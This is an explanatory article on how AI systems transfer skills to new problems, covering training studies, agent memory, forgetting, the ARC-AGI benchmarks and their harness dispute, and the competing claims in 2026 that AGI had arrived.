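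$$\hat w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{1 \times 3 + 2 \times 6}{1^2 + 2^2 + 0.25} \approx 2.86$$

Here x is the distance on each receipt, y is the price, and σ² is the amount of random error the method allows for, set at 0.25 as in those experiments. The predicted price is 4 × 2.86, or about £11.43. It is slightly low because the method allows for random error and has only two receipts to work from. More receipts would bring it closer to £12. A model trained only on rates of £1 and £2 would use £2, the closer of the two, and predict £8.

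For retraining, suppose another model stores the rate as a parameter. The parameter starts at 2 because the model learnt the prices of an older, cheaper courier. The model's predictions for the two receipts are £1 and £2 too low. Each round of training multiplies each error by that receipt's distance, adds the results, and raises the parameter by a tenth of the total. The first round adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2), or 0.5, which makes the rate 2.5. The next two rounds bring it to 2.75 and then 2.875, so the model predicts £11.50.

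The two answers are almost the same, but the models are in different states. The in-context model's parameters haven't changed, so it has lost nothing, but it will need the receipts again in the next conversation. The retrained model no longer needs them, but it also quotes £11.50 for a 4 km delivery by the older courier, which should cost £8. A real language model has billions of parameters and could learn a separate rate for each courier if its training covered both. However, the same conflict can arise wherever two skills depend on the same parameters.

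### Training on problems with checkable answers

Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Developers would benefit greatly if training in these subjects also made a model better at law or medicine, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

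In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learnt by reinforcement learning, and the other by imitating correct solutions that a larger model had written. The researchers then tested both copies on other subjects.

| Test | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
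|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Common-sense questions (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but only the one trained by reinforcement learning improved on every other test in the table. Some of the gains may be less impressive than they look, because a model straight from pre-training often answers in the wrong format. Part of the jump in the planning score could come from learning to give answers that the scoring program can read.

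*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects used for that training and fell by 3.2 points in others. Results varied widely, with 12 of the 18 models getting worse outside their training subjects and eight getting worse even within them. The models also had different developers and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training subject.

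Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects that need specialised knowledge, using 40,000 problems for each. Training in mathematics also helped with programming but made the model worse on the tests that included law, medicine and finance. None of the copies improved significantly across the subjects outside its training. Longer training widened the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

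The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hu and colleagues began with a model that had already learnt from a stronger reasoning model, so it had fewer easy improvements left to make. In Huan and colleagues' study, the medical score rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 27.4 in mathematics. A plausible explanation is that practice in mathematics teaches a model to work carefully through steps, which helps with programming and some science questions. It cannot supply facts about drugs or court rulings that the model never learnt.

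More recent work suggests that how well a skill transfers depends on how the training answers are scored, as well as on the subject of the training problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on mathematics with training on ordinary chat requests, where a second model scores the answers because no program can check them. The chat training improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training with a program that checks answers brought only limited gains on open-ended requests, whatever the training problems were.

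Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that training on games can also improve a model's reasoning. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, then tested each on the same 3,100 new reasoning problems. The original model solved 56.0% of them, compared with 63.5% after training on games, 62.3% after mathematics and 59.0% after programming. Games helped most with algebra and puzzles about networks, while mathematics helped most with geometry.

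Games lead mathematics by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for chance in which problems were in the test, but not for chance differences between training runs, so a repeat could reverse the order. Tests on competition mathematics and real software repairs were inconclusive, so the evidence for spillover is strongest between kinds of short reasoning problem and much weaker for practical work. Unwanted traits can also spread from narrow training.

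### Notes and self-made tools

An agent that works on a long task can write down what it has learnt and read it later. These notes let it reuse lessons without retraining, even after the original conversation has become too long to fit in the model's input. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested such a system on 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents, talk to a simulated customer, and make the right changes to a database. It attempted each task four times.

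After each attempt, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". When the agent learnt only whether it had succeeded, these rules raised the success rate of Mistral Large, a model whose parameters are public, to 1.6 times that of an agent that could search the documents but kept no notes. When the agent also received the correct list of actions after a failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that baseline. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, such corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

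Because the agent repeated the same tasks, these results are better evidence of memory than of transfer to new problems. An agent that has just seen the right list of actions can follow it the next time the same customer calls. In the version with only pass-or-fail feedback, the agent gets less information, but the task still repeats. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory software, though they have released their data and test code for others to check.

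A model can benefit from notes that another model wrote. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it read Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points when it read Mistral's. But how much notes help depends on which model reads them. In the Craftax experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower with the notes and advice than without them, although GPT-5.6 Terra benefited from them at the same level of effort.

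An agent can store working programs as well as advice. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes small programs for tasks it has learnt to do, keeps them in a library, and combines them later. A stored program does the same thing each time, whereas a model has to reinterpret a written rule whenever it reads it.

Agents usually shorten their notes as the notes grow, which can remove important information. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's memory lost 60% of the facts in it. Some limits on the agent's behaviour also disappeared without warning. An instruction such as "never email customers directly" may look unimportant when the notes are summarised, but it matters when the agent is about to send an email.

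### Negative transfer and forgetting

Negative transfer occurs when something learnt on one problem makes a system worse at another. Hu and colleagues report that the accuracy of Fino1-8B, a model trained on financial reasoning, at checking claims against tables fell from 64.2% before that training to 48.4% after it. Notes can cause the same problem. Tablan and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model did worse with another model's notes than with none, because the notes recorded the habits of the model that wrote them along with the facts.

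Researchers call it forgetting when new training damages a skill the system already had, or catastrophic forgetting if the loss is severe. The imitation-trained model of Huan and colleagues improved at mathematics, but its score for following instructions fell by 27 percentage points. Every update changes parameters that other skills may use, and the new training data contains no information about which old skills to protect.

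Some of the loss can be superficial. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which a model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it properly to the old task. Freezing the lower layers prevented most of the damage in these experiments. They also report that sequential training can weaken a model's safety behaviour along with its general ability. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may therefore need to repeat both its safety and accuracy tests.

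Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than imitation. *RL's Razor* (2025) explains this by how far training moves a model's outputs from what they were before. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own attempts, so training mostly makes some of its existing answers more likely. In imitation, it learns to reproduce answers written by a person or another model, which can move its outputs much further. In the study's experiments, how far the outputs moved on the new task predicted how much the model forgot.

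The explanation is incomplete, however. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds less forgetting after reinforcement learning, but distance and forgetting have a correlation of only 0.52, and a larger distance doesn't always mean more forgetting. Huan and colleagues measured how far training had shifted the model's internal activity on tasks that involve little reasoning. The shift was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitation (38.2), yet the average score on those tasks was 53.2% after reinforcement learning and only 21.1% after imitation.

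### Learning after release

Developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed after release. A user may spend an afternoon teaching it an office's filing rules, but the next user's copy will not have learnt them. Even for the first user, the model can apply the rules only while they remain in the conversation or in saved notes. This helps explain why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

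Continual learning is the attempt to teach a system new skills without losing earlier ones. Established ways to reduce forgetting during training include mixing old examples into the new ones (in the courier example, the older courier's receipts), penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for old tasks, and giving each task its own part of the network. Hou and colleagues report that models with up to 10 billion parameters absorbed new bodies of text with almost no loss when the training data included a small share of the old text and the size of the updates followed a suitable schedule.

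Such methods still need someone to run the training, and they work best when the old data is available. In an August 2026 survey, Hou and colleagues describe a shift away from treating a model's parameters as the only place learning can happen. Researchers now also work on agents that update their notes, tools and working procedures after release, and on models that adjust themselves while in use. *Beyond Static Models*, a March 2026 survey, still organises the field by stages of training, covering further pre-training, fine-tuning, and updates to a model's values and behaviour.

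Developers keep a released model fixed partly because of computing costs, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is that it loses its certification. By the time a company depends on a model, people have tested its accuracy, searched it for dangerous behaviour and perhaps approved it for a particular job. These checks cover one exact set of parameters, so if the model changed every night, the previous day's tests would no longer apply. The paper proposes a way for a model to update itself without altering the released file. It divides the argument for this method into eight steps, supports one with a proof and six with measurements, and leaves the last one open.

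## How is the ability to handle new problems tested?

A student who scores 95% in an exam may understand the subject, or may have practised on an old paper with nearly the same questions. Similarly, an AI system may score highly because it can transfer its skills to new problems, or only because the problems were familiar. It is harder to tell which explains an AI system's score, because a language model learns from a large share of the public internet, its developer may add specially written practice problems, and outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

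Researchers call it contamination when test questions get into the training data. Testers can prevent the simplest kind by keeping their questions secret, so that no model can memorise the answers. But a developer can still train a model on thousands of problems of the same type, so the secret questions are not very new to it. To test transfer, testers either change a rule in a familiar task or invent problems unlike any in the training data.

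### Changing a rule in a familiar task

One way to test a model is to have it add 35 and 47 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. The answer is 83, whereas in base 10 it is 82. The method is the same except that the carry comes at nine instead of ten, but ordinary text contains far more sums in base 10. A model that has learnt how addition works should be able to adjust, while one that relies on remembered sums will probably answer 82.

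Wu, Qiu and colleagues built eleven tasks on this principle for *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). The tasks included arithmetic in unusual bases, chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, and a version of the programming language Python that counts from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 and other models of the time kept some of their ability on the altered tasks, but did consistently worse than on the originals. The researchers also used simple questions to check whether the models understood the new rules, because a model could fail just by misunderstanding them.

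Much smaller changes can also lower scores. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues took school mathematics problems from a popular test and replaced the names and numbers. Models did worse even when only the numbers changed. When the researchers added an irrelevant detail, accuracy fell by as much as 65%. In one problem, five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

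Such a drop suggests that part of the original score depended on familiarity, but it doesn't prove that the model was only reciting. People also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, so it helps to test people on the altered task too. Altered tasks can also become familiar, since a short program can generate millions of base-9 sums for training. The models in both studies are also now several generations old.

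Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, is one source of evidence about newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports how Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, performed on it. In a game built from common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before it made a move, so it can't have learnt them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on common kinds of puzzle games. That is plausible, but the results don't show what Anthropic used for training, and a result from one unusual game is weak evidence.

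### Puzzles with a hidden rule

François Chollet took the other approach and invented new problems. He designed his 2019 ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize, a non-profit he co-founded in 2024, runs the tests. Its donors include AI companies, though it says they have no influence over the results.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. In an invented example, every input contains several shapes, and every output shows only the largest, in red. The solver must then produce the output for a new input. The grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns and use ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles should not help, and each provides too few examples for the usual kind of training.

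*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the average time a person needs as about 30 seconds for an original ARC-AGI puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the same format, but its puzzles may require applying several rules in sequence or use a small shape as a symbol for what should happen elsewhere in the grid. More than 400 untrained people helped check that the puzzles were solvable.

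Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% through test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on a problem's own examples. Language models that answered without reasoning did badly throughout. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, were the first general-purpose models to make real progress.

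ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, which runs to 20 November 2026, ten entries share a score of 98.5%. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose even faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. The winning team's model had only four billion parameters, so the two scores come from very different kinds of system.

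ARC Prize suspects that models' familiarity with its puzzles explains part of this rise. The puzzle files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained the numbers but did not mention ARC or any colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Because the colour code is arbitrary, the model's training data almost certainly included ARC material.

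*ARC-AGI-3* also describes how such training could defeat a secret test. A developer has a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, uses a program to check the solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, most puzzles in the secret test will resemble something in the training data. The winning team of 2025 openly trained on artificial puzzles. ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with the large commercial models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

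The colour code is good evidence that a model has been exposed to ARC, but much weaker evidence of how much that exposure raised its scores. ARC's practice puzzles are public and widely discussed online, so a model could pick up the code without learning anything that helps it find a new rule. Still, the public and secret puzzles were similar enough that intensive practice on the public ones could help with the secret ones, and ARC Prize designed its next test to avoid this.

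### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. A player might press a key, see a block move, steer it into a coloured square and notice that a shape elsewhere has rotated. The player has to work out from clues like these what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

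Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, while later ones combine what the player has learnt. To limit the use of outside knowledge, the designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". The player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that move with a purpose.

ARC Prize also required each game to be new compared with existing video games and with the other games in the set. To check that the games in the set differed enough from each other, it compared the lengths of programs that solve them. Suppose one 200-line program solves game A and another solves game B. If a single program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both, the games probably count as too similar because they share so much logic. The paper gives no comparable measurement of similarity to existing video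 games, and a language model may have learnt about thousands of those.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "Semi-Private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. It deliberately gave the secret games a wider range of mechanics than the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles. Testing commercial models sends the games through the companies' own servers. The companies agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some of it may leak over time.

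Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had 90 minutes, one attempt at each game and no instructions, and they earned an extra $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and revised or dropped the others.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. In total, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

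### Counting actions

A system could solve some games by trying everything, so the score depends on how many actions it takes to complete a level. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. The score for one level is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is the human baseline, which is the median number among the people who completed the level on their first attempt. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%. A simple ratio would have given it 50%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise wasteful play more heavily. The cap of 1.15 gives a little credit for beating people but stops one lucky shortcut from distorting the result. (Squaring the cap would allow 132% for a level, although the paper's text puts the maximum at 115%.)

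Official runs end a level once the system has used five times the human number of actions, so a system gets at least 4% for a level it completes and nothing for one it doesn't. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A system that completes the first three levels in the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%, for the game. If it needs twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 10%.

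The final score is the average over all games, so very different performances can produce the same score. For example, a system scores 25% if it matches the human baseline on a quarter of the games and fails the rest completely, or if it finishes every game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as its baseline, so one lucky early choice could decide a score. Switching to the median and raising the cap from 100% to 115% increased the scores of both people and AI systems by about half a percentage point.

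### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

No leading model scored as high as 1% when the games came out in March 2026. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Simple exploration had done better in a trial competition the year before. The winner, a small network that learnt which actions changed the screen, scored 12.58%, although that competition used only three hidden games.

On 9 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize attributed the result to stronger logical reasoning. But as The Decoder points out, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Anthropic did not explain the gain. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less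 over Opus 4.8 and was roughly level with two other models. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably overstates how much Opus 5 improved at unfamiliar games in general.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation. These features keep the model's private reasoning between requests and shorten older material when the conversation gets too long.

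Astra also needed little experience of each game. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The organization had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

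Several other models have since come close to the maximum:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
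| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October) | 61.3% | 2.82% |

ARC Prize does not name the harness beside these scores. Its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the newest scores are probably not comparable with Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness.

The lower half of the table shows that a model's score on one test can be a poor predictor of its score on another. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, differ by about two percentage points on the still puzzles and by 70 on the games. Inkling may have had more practice with the puzzle format, or it may be poor at exploring and at keeping track of a long game. Different harnesses could also explain part of the gap.

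### Why memory of earlier steps matters

OpenAI had reported the effect of the harness about five weeks before Astra's release. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on simple grid games was surprising because the model had completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders attribute much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

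The model Sol reasons privately before each action, but the harness deleted that reasoning once Sol had acted. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Suppose that on move 12 it works out that touching a blue square swaps left and right, and plans its next five moves around that rule. On move 13, it has to discover the rule again unless its notes mention the swap.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only about 42 screens fit. People take around 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model reached the end.

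OpenAI reran the 25 public games, this time keeping Sol's reasoning and summarising older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol's parameters stay fixed during play, so deleting earlier text also deletes what it has learnt about the game. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

The comparison doesn't show how much each of the two settings contributed. OpenAI also ran the experiment itself, on games that anyone can download. But ARC Prize later found the same pattern when it tested Astra on the Semi-Private games:

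| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. Even with no reasoning, Astra scored higher than it did with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The bottom row also suggests that saved reasoning explains only part of the gain. A model with reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to keep, yet Astra's score still rose by more than 60 points, so better handling of the long history probably helped a great deal.

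Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its working in its visible replies, which this harness carries forward. Chance may also play a part, because ARC Prize scores only one run per condition.

### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize kept its harness minimal so that the test would measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who build software around it. In its view, a future AGI should not need special help with each new task. A shared interface also makes it easier to compare models from different companies. Tests before the launch supported ARC Prize's concern about human help. A harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. The model could evidently read the screen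 and play well with the right strategy, but people had supplied much of that strategy, and it did not work everywhere.

OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations, as they do in its products. A test that switches these features off measures the model in conditions most users never encounter. The settings also contain no information about ARC's games.

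Chollet accepted much of this argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that companies will then use different settings, which could make comparisons less equal, but he finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

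The harness that keeps the model's reasoning seems fairer for comparisons with people. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next, and they would surely have scored worse otherwise. The Standard harness tests more narrowly whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down. That ability is useful, and every company's model takes the same test, but a low score may reflect poor notes rather than poor learning.

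Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. At Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did so. On the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement in two months. TNW also objects that an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This matters less than it might, because any customer can switch on the same features.

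Companies can also choose which run to report. OpenAI gave Astra's score as 98.6% in its draft announcement and 99.99% in the published version. The difference is trivial here, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise the wider habit of "benchmaxxing", their term for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves.

### What the games leave out

In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player who has worked out a rule can rely on it. In a hospital, the same treatment may help one patient and harm another, and a doctor has to act without knowing which will happen. The games are also turn-based, so nothing changes while the player thinks.

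Every level of these games has a definite winning state. The player has to discover that goal, which is harder than being told it, but never has to decide what is worth achieving. By contrast, someone whose job is to improve a school has to decide what counts as improvement, persuade others to agree, and perhaps wait years to find out whether their changes worked.

Most games take a person only a few minutes, and a system can do well without remembering anything about a game afterwards. A system could therefore get a perfect score and still have the weakness in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in earlier models. The score also doesn't measure the cost of learning. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game for 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

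The ARC-AGI-3 score also counts only a system's actions during play, although Chollet's definition of intelligence takes account of prior knowledge. A model trained on a million similar games would still get full credit for learning each new one quickly. The secrecy and novelty of the games are meant to prevent such training, but both protections weaken as developers become familiar with the format.

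ARC Prize looks for signs of such training by comparing scores on the public and Semi-Private games. For ARC-AGI-3, however, its documents conflict on which games are harder. The paper describes the public games as easier than the secret ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the Semi-Private set. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones, which fits the paper's description. Until ARC Prize settles which set is harder, a gap between the two scores is difficult to interpret.

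ARC Prize does not treat Astra's result as proof of AGI, and it is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation. Those tests will be harder to score, because a program can check whether a player has won a game more easily than whether a new idea is good.

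## Are today's systems general?

The leading AI systems of 2026 can handle a far wider range of problems than earlier ones, and some have settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. But they become less reliable as tasks get longer, and robots are still worse than children at many physical tasks. Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, and the best-known announcements in 2026 that AGI had arrived either relied on an unusual definition or included none.

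### Three announcements

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing that week, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and said "it might be about this model". He was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the next one.

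On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that financial markets reacted little. Huang had made the same claim in March, months before Astra existed. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that it already could, adding that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) notes that few AI researchers accept this test. One successful product might be enough to pass it, which is also a weakness of the profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on.

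Elon Musk went further on 22 November, writing on X that superintelligence had arrived and welcoming readers to the singularity. He was replying to a comment about a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, and the singularity is a hypothetical period in which such AI greatly speeds up technological change. El Cronista (2026) notes that Musk did not name the model he meant or offer specific evidence in the post.

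All three men have money at stake. Brockman and Musk run AI companies, and Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. That is a reason to check their claims, though it doesn't make them false. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", so even OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how much the label matters.

### The replies

ARC Prize, whose games Astra had just mastered, said the model was meaningful progress towards generalisation but that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Its test covers one part of intelligence, the ability to work out unfamiliar situations efficiently. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there may never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general. He also expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

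The AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, replied to Brockman and Huang on 10 September in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper objects that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It compares Astra with tests proposed since Alan Turing's. It finds evidence on several parts of general intelligence but no direct evaluation of Astra on others. It also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's best-known mathematical proof, for example, came from a more capable internal model, so it does not count as Astra's achievement.

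Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had explained his main objection before Astra's release, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He thinks people confuse high scores on tests, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

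At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, chose ten very different tasks for a bet and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. According to a forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said when Astra appeared that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived in a barely competent form, objects that several of the tasks would require something closer to superintelligence. The objection is reasonable, because failing a test that most educated adults would also fail does not show that a system falls short of human generality.

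Yann LeCun replied to Musk the same day with examples from the physical world. He pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still places AGI in the future, though he did not answer these claims directly. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that he now expects it in two to three years, down from five to ten in December 2025. In April 2026 he listed what he thought was missing: models did not keep learning from new experiences, lost track of information over long tasks, and made elementary reasoning mistakes even though they could solve hard mathematical problems.

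### Scores that rise together

A model that does well on science questions usually also does well on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this pattern to build its Epoch Capabilities Index. It cannot simply average the scores, because few models have taken every test and 60% may be excellent on one test and poor on another. It therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, looking for the numbers that best reproduce the known scores:

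$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch puts the capability of GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. For an invented test with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, the formula gives these models expected scores of 8%, 50% and 85%, respectively.

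A single number per model predicts scores reasonably well, which suggests a common factor behind them. The predictions would be poor if skill in programming were unrelated to skill in science. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago, and many took it as evidence of a general mental ability.

Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports Blaise Agüera y Arcas's argument that predicting text well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Agüera y Arcas therefore thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, even though they were barely articulate.

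However, scores can rise together without any transfer between subjects. With each new model, developers usually add computing power, data and practice problems in many fields at once. If a school hired better tutors for French, mathematics and music, its marks in all three would rise, even if no pupil had used mathematics to learn French. Experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on another can distinguish transfer from the effect of improving training in every subject. In the experiments described earlier, there was some transfer between kinds of short reasoning problem, but much less to practical work.

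A common factor also allows large exceptions, such as the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small on ARC's games. The index reflects only the abilities its tests measure, so a model's score could rise steadily without the model getting any better at, say, remembering a colleague's preferences for a year.

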